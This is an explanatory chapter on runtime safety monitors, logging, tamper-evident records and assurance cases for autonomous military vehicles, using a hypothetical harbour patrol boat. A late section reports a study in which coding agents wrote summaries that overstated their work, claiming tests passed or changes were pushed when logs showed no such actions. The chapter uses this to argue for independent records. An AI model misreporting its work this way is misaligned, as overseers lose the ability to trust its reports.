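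ASTM, an international standards body, published a standard for using the method on uncrewed aircraft in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The revised version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, divides the work between four components. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, a recovery function provides the backup, and a switch selects which output reaches the aircraft. The threshold that triggers the switch is based on the limits that the aircraft must never cross. On the patrol boat, the threshold would have to be far enough inside the boat's limits for the backup to keep the boat within them.

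Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explain two of its principles that matter to a commander. First, engineers must check the protective components as rigorously as they would have checked the function those components protect against, so a monitor on software that could kill someone needs the most rigorous checks. Second, every condition in which the vehicle will operate needs a monitor that can detect a problem and a recovery function that can deal with it. If either is missing, engineers must build it or forbid the vehicle to operate in that condition. For example, the patrol boat should not sail towards a low sun if nothing on board can detect a wooden dinghy against it.

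### Why engineers can prove things about the monitor

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification in every case the specification covers, whereas testing only samples those cases. In outline, the proof for a monitor assumes that the boat starts in S. The monitor allows a proposed command only if it would keep the boat in S. Otherwise the backup takes over, and by definition the backup keeps the boat in S. The boat therefore never leaves S, whatever the navigation software proposes.

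That argument doesn't depend on how the navigation works, so it applies equally to a neural network or a human skipper. A direct proof that a learned controller avoids dinghies would have to cover every image its camera could produce, and nobody can specify exactly which images contain a dinghy. Researchers have proved safety properties for some neural-network controllers, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that such systems are often too complex for rigorous guarantees.

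Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace a safety proof even for the backup controller. The monitor checks each backup plan before relying on it, and if no new plan passes, the vehicle follows the last one that did. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s without collisions, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

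Because the proof does not depend on the complex controller, developers can update that controller without repeating the proof. This helps with the monthly updates that would otherwise reset the patrol boat's test hours. But an update can still change the accident rate. If the navigation software proposes a dangerous command once every 10 hours and the monitor fails to stop one in 1,000 of them, the boat has about one collision per 10,000 hours, which is the staff's limit. If an update makes the software propose a dangerous command every hour, the collision rate rises tenfold, even with the same monitor.

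The same arithmetic can shorten testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor fails less than once in 1,000 dangerous commands, testers need about 3,000 such commands without a failure. They can stage these with simulated ferries instead of waiting for them during 30,000 hours at sea. They would still have to measure how often the software proposes dangerous commands in the real harbour, and the staged cases would have to resemble the real ones.

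### What the proof leaves out

The monitor relies on sensor data to check commands. If the wooden dinghy is missing from that data, the command to continue passes every check. When the monitor and the navigation software share a detector, a failure in that detector affects both. A monitor with its own short-range sensor would give better protection, although that sensor might miss wood too.

The proof also describes a mathematical model of the vehicle, which real vehicles do not follow exactly. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a monitor called Guardrails on the X-62A, a modified F-16, in September 2024. Guardrails blends the two commands instead of switching between them:

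u = (1 − λ) × u_des + λ × u_b, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the remaining safety margin and β sets how sharply the monitor intervenes. λ is close to 0 far from a limit, where the pilot has full control, and reaches 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control. A human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits over five flights and 14 test scenarios, but the guardrails kept the jet between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet and inside a geographic boundary.

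In the tests that capped the force on the pilot at 4 g (four times the force of gravity), the jet exceeded the cap by fractions of a g. The model treated the aircraft as a single point, ignored wind and simplified the delay between a command and the jet's response. Singletary and colleagues attribute the overshoot to the simplified delay. The overshoot was harmless at 4 g, and a slightly lower setting would have kept the force within the cap. The jet also bounced gently when the pilot kept pushing against the altitude floor. The team could have reduced the bouncing by taking more control from the pilot, but chose not to.

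No proof can show that engineers chose the right limits. Suppose they prove that the patrol boat never comes within 50 metres of another vessel. At 25 knots, its wake could still capsize a kayak 60 metres away. The monitor would have worked as specified, but nobody had listed wakes as a hazard. Engineers can find such hazards through hazard analysis and operators' near-miss reports.

Limits can also conflict. The boat might be able to avoid a dinghy only by entering the ferry lane, which its fence forbids. Hobbs and colleagues describe aircraft designs that keep the monitors separate and respond to the most urgent danger first, even if that means crossing a geographic boundary. Designs that handle all the limits together can find a better escape, but they cost more and take longer to develop. With separate monitors, someone has to rank the limits in advance, and the commander who accepts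 the risk should know the ranking.

### The system that pulls fighters out of dives

The monitor with the longest public record of saves is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which checks human pilots and entered service on US F-16s in 2014. According to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

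The system repeatedly predicts the path the jet would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g. It compares that path with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. When the predicted path touches the buffer, the system carries out the manoeuvre, then releases control as soon as the jet will clear the ground.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio from another aircraft. Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

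Although this is a safety system, its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system stays off during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when a part it depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose a setting with smaller buffers for low flying, or turn the system off. Each exception reduces protection, but the designers accepted this because a pilot who switched the system off would have none.

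To decide what counts as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and start a recovery when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to decide that an intervention is justified if less than 1.5 seconds remain before a recovery would scrape the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. At its average rate of descent, the Arizona jet fell about 1,400 feet in 1.5 seconds.

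In the latest count, reported in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said the ground collision avoidance system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* also reports 12 F-16s saved, along with three F-22s. Before the system entered service, its backers expected it to save 14 F-16s and 10 people over the fleet's remaining life, according to DefenceTalk. That forecast covered only the US Air Force, while the latest count may include other countries' jets.

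Most of the credit for saving those pilots probably belongs to Auto GCAS, though some might have survived without it. Popular Science describes two who passed out over Nevada, woke during the automatic pull-up and helped to recover the aircraft. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that a Taiwanese F-16V pilot passed out in December 2025, fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 and woke after repeated radio calls. Taiwan's F-16Vs did not yet have Auto GCAS. But the Nevada recoveries began lower, at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet. At the Arizona jet's rate of descent, 2,600 feet leaves about three seconds to wake up and pull out.

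Another Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026. A former instructor warned against simply blaming the jet's lack of Auto GCAS, because the system cannot act if the mission computer fails.

### How pilots came to trust it

Hobbs and colleagues review research on pilots' attitudes to Auto GCAS, which found that the order of the requirements was critical to acceptance. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. One reason is that the system saves about one F-16 a year across the whole fleet, so nearly every pilot will finish a career without needing it, and a false pull-up could be the only time they see it act.

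Pilots also liked the manoeuvre because it matched their own training. A more sophisticated system that computed a different escape for each dive would have made it harder for pilots to tell whether the jet was recovering or malfunctioning. Test pilots trusted the system more because they knew it was 98 per cent reliable and could switch it off. Pilots learn about the system in training, and symbols on the head-up display show what it is doing.

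Pilots trust Auto GCAS to do one thing, in conditions that their training covers. They can check that narrow claim, which suits the specificity that Lee and See describe. An operator should not be expected to trust the patrol boat's whole navigation system as readily, but might come to trust a stop function that works this way. The off switch is harder to copy, because a pilot who turns off Auto GCAS risks mostly the pilot's own life, while an operator on shore who turned off the boat's monitor would be risking the family in the dinghy. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will put the system on its fighters.

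### Machine-learning pilots on the X-62A

Machine-learning agents have flown the X-62A, a two-seat test aircraft at Edwards Air Force Base in California, against a crewed F-16 in practice dogfights. The base reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Between some of the early tests, engineers swapped one set of algorithms for another on board in minutes, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The programme could not have kept up that pace if it had to re-verify all its flight software after every change.

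The team could do this because engineers did not change the "safety trips" when they upgraded the aircraft in 2022 to carry the learned software. The Air Current describes these as a system that monitors more than 200 limits to keep the aircraft within a safe range. Engineers had proven the system in the late 1990s.

The other protection was a safety pilot, always aboard and able to disengage the agent. FlightGlobal reports that the safety pilots did not have to intervene in the dogfight trials. No one touched the controls in May 2024 either, when the agents flew with the US Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, in the front seat. In February 2026, The Aviationist described newer tests of software for evading missiles, again with pilots aboard.

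The team also increased the danger gradually, starting with defensive manoeuvres before moving to nose-to-nose attacks. In the closest passes, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart, and a safety pilot who had waited until then to judge what the agent was about to do would have been too late.

These flights are good evidence that engineers can safely experiment with learned pilots when they have old, well-understood limits and an alert human pilot on board. They are much weaker evidence about how safe the agents are on their own. The software kept changing, and even if one version had flown all 21 flights without an intervention, it might still need one as often as about every seven flights. Programme staff also told I-Connect007 that the agents behaved somewhat differently in the air than in simulation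 (*ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*). The patrol boat has no safety pilot aboard, so a commander who borrows this approach needs something else to fill that role.

### Fences, timers, locks and lost links

Some limits do not require the monitor to judge the complex software. Nagarajan and colleagues note that designers can bound a vehicle's area, altitude, speed or time in operation. A geographic fence keeps the patrol boat out of the ferry lane no matter what mistakes the dinghy detector makes. The boat must start turning before it reaches the line, so the fence needs the same stopping calculation as any other limit. Singletary and colleagues report that a small drone with this kind of monitor stopped from over 100 km an hour without crossing its fence.

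A fence depends on an accurate position for the boat, and an enemy can broadcast false satellite-navigation signals. ASTM's input manager is meant to catch bad data by comparing independent measurements. If the satellite position jumps 300 metres in a second while the boat's speed sensor shows 8 knots, the monitor can reject it. An enemy could instead shift the position by only one metre a second and move the boat 300 metres in five minutes. The monitor would need another reference to catch this, such as the radar outline of the harbour wall.

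Time limits are useful when evidence covers only certain conditions. If testers have certified the boat only for daylight, a timer that ends the patrol 30 minutes before sunset keeps a delayed boat from operating at dusk. A unit might allow an interceptor to fire only during the ten minutes when controllers have closed the airspace.

A weapon lock is a kind of interlock, a device that prevents two conditions from occurring together. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a lift whose doors cannot open while it is moving. On an armed boat, engineers could leave a gap in the firing circuit that only a person can close, so that a software fault alone could not fire the gun. But the lock controls only when the gun can fire, not what it hits, so once the person closes the circuit, the safety of everyone nearby depends on the targeting again.

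Engineers usually detect a lost radio link by having the shore station send a regular signal, or heartbeat, and having the boat start a countdown when the signal stops. With a 30-second countdown, the boat would travel about 120 metres at 8 knots before reacting. A shorter countdown would interrupt patrols whenever a passing ship briefly blocked the signal. The boat's response needs as much thought as the countdown, because an enemy with a jammer can trigger it at will. If the boat always returns to the pier, a smuggler can clear the harbour of patrols by jamming the link, but if it carries on, operators can't stop it. As a compromise, the boat might leave the ferry lane, continue at low speed for ten minutes with its weapon locked, and then return.

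### When human approval works

ASTM lets a person serve as the recovery function, so the staff can ask, as they would for a machine, whether the operator can detect the problem and act on it in time in every condition where the boat will sail.

Time is the easier part to check. The operator needs long enough to receive the picture, notice the danger, judge it and send a command before the last moment at which the boat can still brake. Suppose these take 1, 15, 10 and 2 seconds, or 28 seconds altogether. With the braking rate above, the time available is:

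| Speed | Distance at which the dinghy appears | Time before the boat must brake | Is 28 seconds enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 knots | 200 metres | 44 seconds | Yes |
| 8 knots | 60 metres | 10 seconds | No |
| 25 knots | 200 metres | 3 seconds | No |

The operator is therefore an effective control in good light at low speed. Against a low sun, when the detector is weakest, the operator adds almost nothing, and the staff should not count them on the worksheet for that case. An operator watching six boats instead of one would need more than 15 seconds to notice the danger, which could change the answer in the first row to "no".

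The operator also needs information that the machine did not produce. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 20 are wrong. A reviewer with separate camera footage might catch 16. A reviewer who sees only the software's label and confidence score cannot tell which are wrong and could approve all 20, leaving a record that a human approved each one. Automation bias makes this worse, since people tend to accept a recommendation that looks routine.

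The system's default when the operator does nothing also matters. If the machine must wait for approval, it doesn't act until the operator responds. That is usually the right default for firing at a target that will still be there in ten minutes, but not for avoiding a collision. If the operator has a veto instead, the machine proceeds unless stopped. When a drone attack leaves seconds to respond, neither arrangement gives a person time to think. The useful human decision then comes earlier, as with Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, when a commander approves the area, the hours and the types of target. Whatever the law requires of human judgement, the people involved have the time and information to exercise it at that stage.

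A unit can plant errors to test whether operator approval works. If supervisors insert 50 wrong recommendations into training sessions and the operators reject 45, the operators catch about 90 per cent of such errors, with a plausible range of 78 to 97 per cent. Supervisors should also plant correct recommendations, because an operator who rejected everything would score 100 per cent. The planted recommendations must arrive at the speed and in the format of real work, since an operator who has five quiet minutes per case in training may have 20 seconds in combat.

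## What logs and mission records can prove

A unit that tests its operators by planting wrong recommendations can score them only if the console records what each operator saw and did. The patrol boat needs a similar record. If it passes a dinghy too closely at dusk, nobody aboard can describe what happened, so engineers have to reconstruct it from the data the boat stored.

### What a log has to contain

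If the boat passed 15 metres from a wooden dinghy without slowing down, engineers would need seven kinds of log entry to explain why and check the explanation.

| Kind of entry | Example from the dinghy pass | What engineers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor inputs | Camera frames, radar returns, position, speed, waves | Whether the dinghy was visible to any sensor |
| Internal estimates and confidence | Possible small craft, confidence 0.31 out of 1 | Whether the software detected it |
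| Options considered | Hold course, slow down or turn, with a score for each | Whether the software rejected a safer choice |
| Commands issued | Hold course at 8 knots | Whether the engines and rudder obeyed |
| Limits triggered | None | Whether the safety monitor should have stepped in |
| Human interventions | Operator pressed stop at 19:42:07 | Whether a person noticed in time |
| Software version | Navigation 4.2, detector 17 | Which test results apply |

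Log entries for human actions need times from both ends of the radio link. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covered 100 studies of autonomous ships and found that unsafe human actions cluster around handovers and emergencies. The log should therefore show when the boat asked for help, when the alert reached the operator's screen, when the operator responded and when the command arrived. If only the boat keeps a log, nobody can tell whether the operator or the radio link caused a delay.

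Storage limits what an autonomous patrol boat can keep. A camera that produces 8 megabits of compressed video a second fills 3.6 gigabytes an hour, so four cameras would fill about 115 gigabytes on an eight-hour patrol. Engineers might keep only the last few minutes and save them permanently when something happens, such as a vessel coming within 100 metres. But if the detector misses a dinghy, nothing triggers the save, and the boat records over the footage that would reveal the mistake. To catch such cases, the boat should also save some minutes at random for people to review.

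### Recording the steps of a decision

The Department of Defense uses the term "cognitive instrumentation" for tools built into an autonomous system that record how it perceives, reasons and plans. It recommends recording during tests and operations, so that testers can trace a bad action to a coding error, a poor algorithm, too little training data or a faulty sensor.

The dinghy pass could have several causes. The sun might have washed out the camera image. The detector, trained on too few wooden boats, might have given a clearly visible dinghy a confidence of 0.31, when the boat ignores anything below 0.5. The detector might have recognized the dinghy with high confidence, but the software that follows objects from frame to frame merged it with a nearby buoy. Or all of these steps might have worked, and a programming mistake in the route planner kept the boat from turning. More training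 images would fix only the second problem, and someone who knew only that the boat failed to turn could not tell which problem it was.

Engineers can test their explanation by replaying the recorded sensor data through the same software version. If the software issues the same commands, the log probably includes everything that affected them. If it doesn't, something missing from the log influenced the boat, such as the order in which messages reached its computer.

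After fixing a fault, engineers can replay the recorded data through the repaired software, but only up to the moment when it acts differently from the original. If the repaired software turns the boat where the original went straight, the next recorded image still shows the view from the straight course. From that point on, engineers need a simulator, which has its own weaknesses.

The Department of Defense warns that recording tools add cost and complexity, can overwhelm testers with data, and may still not make an AI component understandable. The dinghy log can show that the detector's confidence was 0.31, but not why it wasn't 0.8. Recording also uses some of the boat's computing power. If engineers remove the tools before delivery to make the software faster, the navy receives a system slightly different from the one tested.

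### From one event to a new risk rating

A near miss in a log should eventually change what the commander approves. In this invented example, the harbour staff had rated a collision "unlikely" after adding controls, which made the residual risk Medium.

The boat patrols at dusk for 30 nights, and a camera on the shore covers its route. The staff count 600 passes close to small craft in the footage and compare each one with the boat's log. At 8 knots the boat needs about 17 metres to stop and travels another 8 metres during a two-second delay, so they count a detection as late if the craft was less than 25 metres away. They find six failures, four of which appear in the log as late detections. In the other two, the log shows no craft, and the staff know about them only from the shore camera.

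All six failures happened in the 60 passes where the craft had a low sun behind it. The failure rate in that light is 10 per cent, with a plausible range of about 4 to 20 per cent. If earlier sea trials had found one failure in 1,000 passes, that rate would produce six or more failures in only about one in 26,000 sets of 600 passes. The harbour at dusk would clearly differ from the trials, so the staff should not average the two results.

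A missed dinghy matters only if it is in the boat's way. In 30 of the 600 passes, or 5 per cent, the two would have collided if neither had turned. If that share is the same in low sun, the chance of a collision on each low-sun pass is

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or one in 200

With two such passes a night, the staff should expect a collision about every 100 nights. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because the dinghy's skipper might get out of the way. But even at that rate, the boat would have a 74 per cent chance of getting through 30 nights without a collision, so its clean record is not reassuring.

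The staff then return to the Army's risk matrix. One collision in 200 low-sun passes counts as "frequent", which makes the risk Extremely High. Dividing by all passes gives a rate of one in 2,000, which is closer to "occasional" and makes the risk High. The first rate is more useful because it describes the hazard the staff wrote down, but both risk levels exceed the commander's Medium limit, so the commander must add a control or refer the decision to a superior.

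The simplest control is to keep the boat in port until sunset. The log shows no failures in the 540 passes that remain, so by the 3/T rule the failure rate could be as high as about 0.56 per cent. Multiplying by the same 5 per cent gives at most one collision in 3,600 passes, or one every 200 nights at 18 passes a night. The staff therefore have good reason to stop sailing in low sun, but 30 nights of records are too few to rate a collision "unlikely" on the remaining patrols.

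Engineers might prefer to retrain the detector. If they trained the new version on the six failures, replaying those failures would be a poor test of it. To show that the failure rate in low sun is now below 1 per cent, the staff would need about 300 new passes in that light without a failure, which would take 150 nights. Staged trials with an empty dinghy would be quicker and safer.

Companies often publish the distance a system has travelled, which is hard to use in this calculation. MarineLink's *Saronic Completes Multi-Day Corsair Deployment with 24/7 Operations* (2026) describes a week in which the US company Saronic ran eight uncrewed boats over 4,500 nautical miles and completed more than 30 autonomous harbour transits. Even if 30 transits all went perfectly, the true rate of problems could still be almost one in ten. Miles covered offshore would add very little to a harbour commander's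 evidence.

### The crash of the YFQ-42A

The YFQ-42A is an uncrewed jet that General Atomics built for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, in which semi-autonomous aircraft are to fly alongside crewed fighters. On 6 April 2026, one was destroyed in a crash shortly after take-off from the company's airport in the California desert, but nobody was injured. A day later, The Aviationist (2026) could not establish which of the three known aircraft had crashed, or whether a person or the software had been in control.

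The company and the Air Force reviewed the accident together. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes it to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". An autopilot needs both figures because they affect how sharply the aircraft responds when a control surface moves. If the software has the wrong center of gravity, it can move the nose too far or not far enough, and just after take-off the aircraft has little height in which to recover.

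The announcement gives the cause but not the records that led the reviewers to it. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter programmes, said only that the service had "learned from the data". To identify the cause, reviewers would need to separate the loading figures that people entered, the fuel readings, the software's estimate of weight and balance, its commands, and the aircraft's motion. If the inputs were correct and the estimate was wrong, the calculation was at fault. Reviewers could check the estimate by working out the true balance point from the recorded motion. The decision to change the software is consistent with a faulty calculation, though engineers sometimes change software to make it reject bad inputs.

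The fault was in the autopilot, not the AI pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that the autopilot handles the basics of flying, while separate mission software from Shield AI and Collins Aerospace chooses manoeuvres and directs the autopilot. According to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the autopilot was a new high-performance design for this prototype. A pilot who heard only that an autonomous jet had crashed might trust the AI less, although the crash provides almost no evidence about how well the AI chooses manoeuvres. It does show that an autopilot fault can cause a crash even if the AI makes good decisions.

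Technical authorities approved the software change, and the YFQ-42A flew again on 20 May, 44 days after the crash, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026). This follows the risk process fairly closely, since the accident revealed a hazard, engineers added a control, and someone with authority let the flights resume. Helfrich argued that the episode showed the Air Force was right to accept risk in testing instead of in operations. He has a point, because the fault destroyed an aircraft with nobody aboard, before the service had chosen which design to buy.

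But the public account leaves out much of what a commander would want to know, including how many flights the faulty version had made, what tests the new one passed and who accepted the remaining risk. Finding one fault also doesn't show that the new autopilot has no others. In December 2026, Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that a YFQ-42A had fired a missile from its internal weapons bay. Releasing a missile suddenly makes an aircraft lighter and can shift its balance, so the firing tested the kind of calculation that failed in April, but it was a single test.

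### The drone boats that collided

Investigators of the July 2025 collision between two US Navy drone boats off California had an outside record, a video obtained by Reuters. In The Maritime Executive's (2025) description, a grey boat lies still while a black one approaches fast from its starboard side. The black boat hits a wave just before the collision and seems to continue on its course afterwards. The video makes it fairly clear that the black boat did not stop in time, but it cannot show whether its sensors detected the grey boat or whether its software ordered a turn that the boat never made.

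According to the Reuters report in TRT World, the anonymous source who blamed software failures and human error also described communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The source blamed the same combination of problems for an accident a few weeks earlier, when an autonomous boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The captain was thrown into the water and later rescued.

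To check this explanation, investigators would have to compare logs from different companies. If, for example, the autonomy software recorded a stop command at 10:00:03 but the boat's own system never recorded receiving one, the message was probably lost between them. If both recorded it and the boat kept going, the fault lies somewhere after the boat's system received the command, perhaps in the engine controls.

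The Navy and both boat builders declined to comment on the accidents. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. L3Harris said it stood behind its product. The Pentagon did not explain the pause, so the pause is weak evidence about what caused the accidents.

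The YFQ-42A finding is more useful to a commander with a different machine than "software failures and human error," which could describe most accidents with an autonomous boat. General Atomics published no data, but the finding gives the commander something specific to check.

### Keeping a record intact

Investigators can compare two logs only if they know how far apart the clocks were. A clock that runs fast by ten parts in a million gains nearly a second a day. At 25 knots, a two-second disagreement shifts a boat's apparent position by about 26 metres, and it can make a stop command sent before a collision appear to come after it. Computers can set their clocks by satellite, but jamming can block the signal, so each log should record when its clock last synchronised and how far it had drifted.

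A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code, and in practice nobody can find different data that gives the same code. Each log entry gets a code that also depends on the previous one:

code(n) = H(code(n − 1), entry(n))

If someone edits entry 500 to remove a near miss, that entry's code changes, and so does every code after it. An investigator who holds the original final code can recompute the chain and see that the final codes don't match.

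Someone who controls the whole log could edit an entry and recompute every code after it, or delete the last hundred entries and leave a shorter chain that is still consistent. The boat should therefore regularly send its latest code to someone who neither built nor operates it. A 32-byte code every minute is about 46 kilobytes a day, which even a poor radio link could carry. If the boat sent a code at 19:40, any later change to the entries before that time would be detectable.

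The codes can show that a record was changed but cannot restore the original, so someone independent should also hold copies of the records. Copies protect against accidents as well as tampering. When a crash destroys an aircraft, as happened with the YFQ-42A, any data stored only on board may be lost.

All of this establishes that a record has not changed since the system wrote it, but not that the record is correct or complete. If the boat's compass is wrong by ten degrees, the chain will preserve the wrong headings. Logging software may also drop entries when the computer is overloaded, which is when the boat is most likely to be in trouble. Numbering the entries before storing them can expose some gaps, but if the software never detected a dinghy, there is no entry to number.

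Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that when AI agents defend computer networks, a log is evidence of the events it recorded, but not of the intent behind them or the context it left out. An agent might record that it changed a firewall rule, but not the reasons, alternatives or uncertainty that made the change seem sensible. Dykstra thinks the danger is greatest when the process that benefits from a conclusion also produces or selects the evidence for it.

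### When an AI agent describes its own work

AI agents often finish a task by writing a summary of what they did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these summaries with logs from 5,851 real sessions in which developers had used coding agents. The agent wrote each summary itself, while the software around it automatically logged every action, such as reading a file or running a command, for a total of 355,942 actions.

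The researchers used an AI model to split each report into separate claims, then matched each claim to at most one logged action. On average, a report mentioned 9.4 per cent of the actions in its session. When they gave the same model the report alone and asked it to reconstruct the types of action in the log, it scored 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The 9 per cent figure overstates the problem, because a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so a report could hardly have mentioned more. A sentence about updating a dozen files would also count as one action. Omitting one deletion could be more serious than omitting 50 file reads, which may do no harm. The log included 1,148 commands that looked irreversible.

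The pattern of errors is more worrying. When agents followed their original plans, their reports tended to match what they had done. But the further they departed from a plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead of the log, with a correlation of 0.55. A commander who read such a report might wrongly conclude that the mission had gone as intended.

Agents also reported results that the log did not support. In one session the agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log contained no test run. In another it reported sending its changes to a shared server, but it never ran the command to do so. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36. The AI model they had used for the same job accepted 66, so they rightly refused to estimate how often agents make unsupported claims. The hand count does not give that rate either, because the 99 claims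 were not a simple random sample.

The study covers only coding agents, and most of the sessions used one product, so its percentages may not apply to military planning software. But an agent's account of its work calls for caution in both settings, because the account comes from the same process as the agent's actions and a mistake in that process can affect both. If planning software wrongly treats the ferry timetable as checked, it will probably leave the ferries out of the plan and also report that it checked. A separate log of the files it opened would expose the mistake.

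The same problem can arise without any written report. The two dinghies that the patrol boat missed were also absent from its log, because the log's list of nearby vessels came from the detector. A nightly summary from the boat that listed no near misses would agree with the log, but the two would not be independent evidence. The shore camera was valuable because it did not depend on what the boat detected.

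### Recording which AI models helped write the software

Developers increasingly use AI models to write software for military systems, so an investigator may need to know how a fault got into the code. A Pentagon instruction called "Accelerated Mission Software", in force since 8 September 2026, requires software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test their software. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that this record goes into a "comprehensive software evidence package". The package is comparable to a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components.

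Suppose engineers discover that one version of a coding model often confuses metres with feet. The navy could use these records to find every boat whose software that version helped write, and suspend those boats' patrols while engineers checked the code. Without the records, it would have to check every boat or risk an accident.

The record can also show when the same model wrote both the software and its tests. If the model misunderstood the stopping distance, it might make the same mistake in both, and the software would still pass them. The instruction requires developers to treat AI-written code as unverified and a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. MeriTalk reports that AI-written tests need the same or similar scrutiny as tests written by hand, and that outside AI services must let the department audit how its teams use them.

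A list of models and versions alone doesn't show which lines a model wrote or whether the reviewer understood them. The code's version history can help with the first, since it shows who added each line and when. The second is harder to establish, because an approval record looks the same whether the reviewer spent an hour on the change or ten seconds.

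## How an assurance case turns evidence into an argument

The harbour staff now have a simulator report, records of 600 close passes, a proof about the monitor and a reviewer's approval of some AI-written code. They still can't tell whether the patrol boat is safe enough to sail, because nobody has written down which document supports which part of the answer. Engineers record these links in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. They usually call it a safety case when the argument is about safety.

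Argument matters more when testing covers fewer of the conditions a system could face. In slides for testers, CSIAC (2025), a US defence information centre, states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that evaluators will have to describe a system's capabilities, limits and risks beyond the conditions they have tested. Those descriptions rely on reasoning, which other people can challenge only if someone writes it down.

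### The parts of a case

An assurance case has one claim at the top, which must be specific enough that people can say what would count against it. "The boat is safe" is too vague. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI that acts in the physical world, recommends that a top claim identify the system and model versions, the tasks, the operating conditions, who has authority over the machine and how much risk is acceptable. Some of these details are context, which limits what the argument has to cover.

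Engineers then split the top claim into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it. Pomales (2025), in *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness*, describes how US defence programme offices similarly break top-level requirements into smaller ones for developers and check how each would make the system more trustworthy. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which applies the method to a computer replica of UK airspace, calls the explanation of how a team grouped its sub-claims a strategy. The lowest-level claims rest directly on evidence, which can include specifications, test results, formal reviews and simulations, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025).

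People tend to skip the reasoning between evidence and claim. Richard and colleagues worry most about cases that have both claims and evidence but no sound argument connecting them, because those cases look finished. For example, a case might pair a thousand hours of clean trials in open water with a claim about operating in a harbour at dusk, without explaining why the trial results would apply there.

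Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with the top claim in a box and lines running down to the evidence. A table works just as well for a small argument, such as the one about the patrol boat's collision hazard.

### A case for the patrol boat

The staff's top claim might be that the boat, running navigation software 4.2 and detector 17, will collide with a crewed vessel less than once in 10,000 hours of patrol in this harbour, provided it operates after sunset, at no more than 8 knots, in visibility above two nautical miles and outside the ferry lane.

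To hit a dinghy, the boat must either fail to detect it in time or detect it but fail to avoid it. If the staff can show that both failures are rare under the stated conditions, they have most of the argument. They also need to show that the boat stays within those conditions, and that they will find out if any of these claims stops being true.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What it leaves unsupported |
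|---|---|---|
| The boat detects small craft at least 25 metres away | 540 close passes without a low sun, checked against a shore camera, with no late detection | A miss rate of up to 0.56 per cent, and craft that nobody sailed that month |
| Once it detects a craft, the boat stays clear of it | A proof about the monitor, and 3,000 staged dangerous commands without a failure | Craft missing from the sensor data, and limits that conflict |
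| The boat stays within its stated conditions | Trials of the fence, the sunset check and the lost-link routine | A false satellite position that shifts slowly, or a night when nobody loads the keep-out zone |
| The staff learn quickly when a claim stops being true | Logs whose codes expose later edits, and the shore camera | Anything that neither the boat nor the camera recorded |

Each row looks respectable by itself. The trouble starts when the staff add them up, because all the ways of colliding share one allowance. At eight hours a night, 10,000 hours is 1,250 nights, and at 18 close passes a night it is 22,500 passes. Suppose the staff give half of their one permitted collision to craft that the boat misses. That allows one such collision in 45,000 passes. Only 5 per cent of passes would end in a collision if neither vessel turned, so

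miss rate × 0.05 < 1/45,000, which means a miss rate below 1 in 2,250

By the 3/T rule, the staff need 6,750 clean passes to show that, or 375 nights of them. They have 540 passes.

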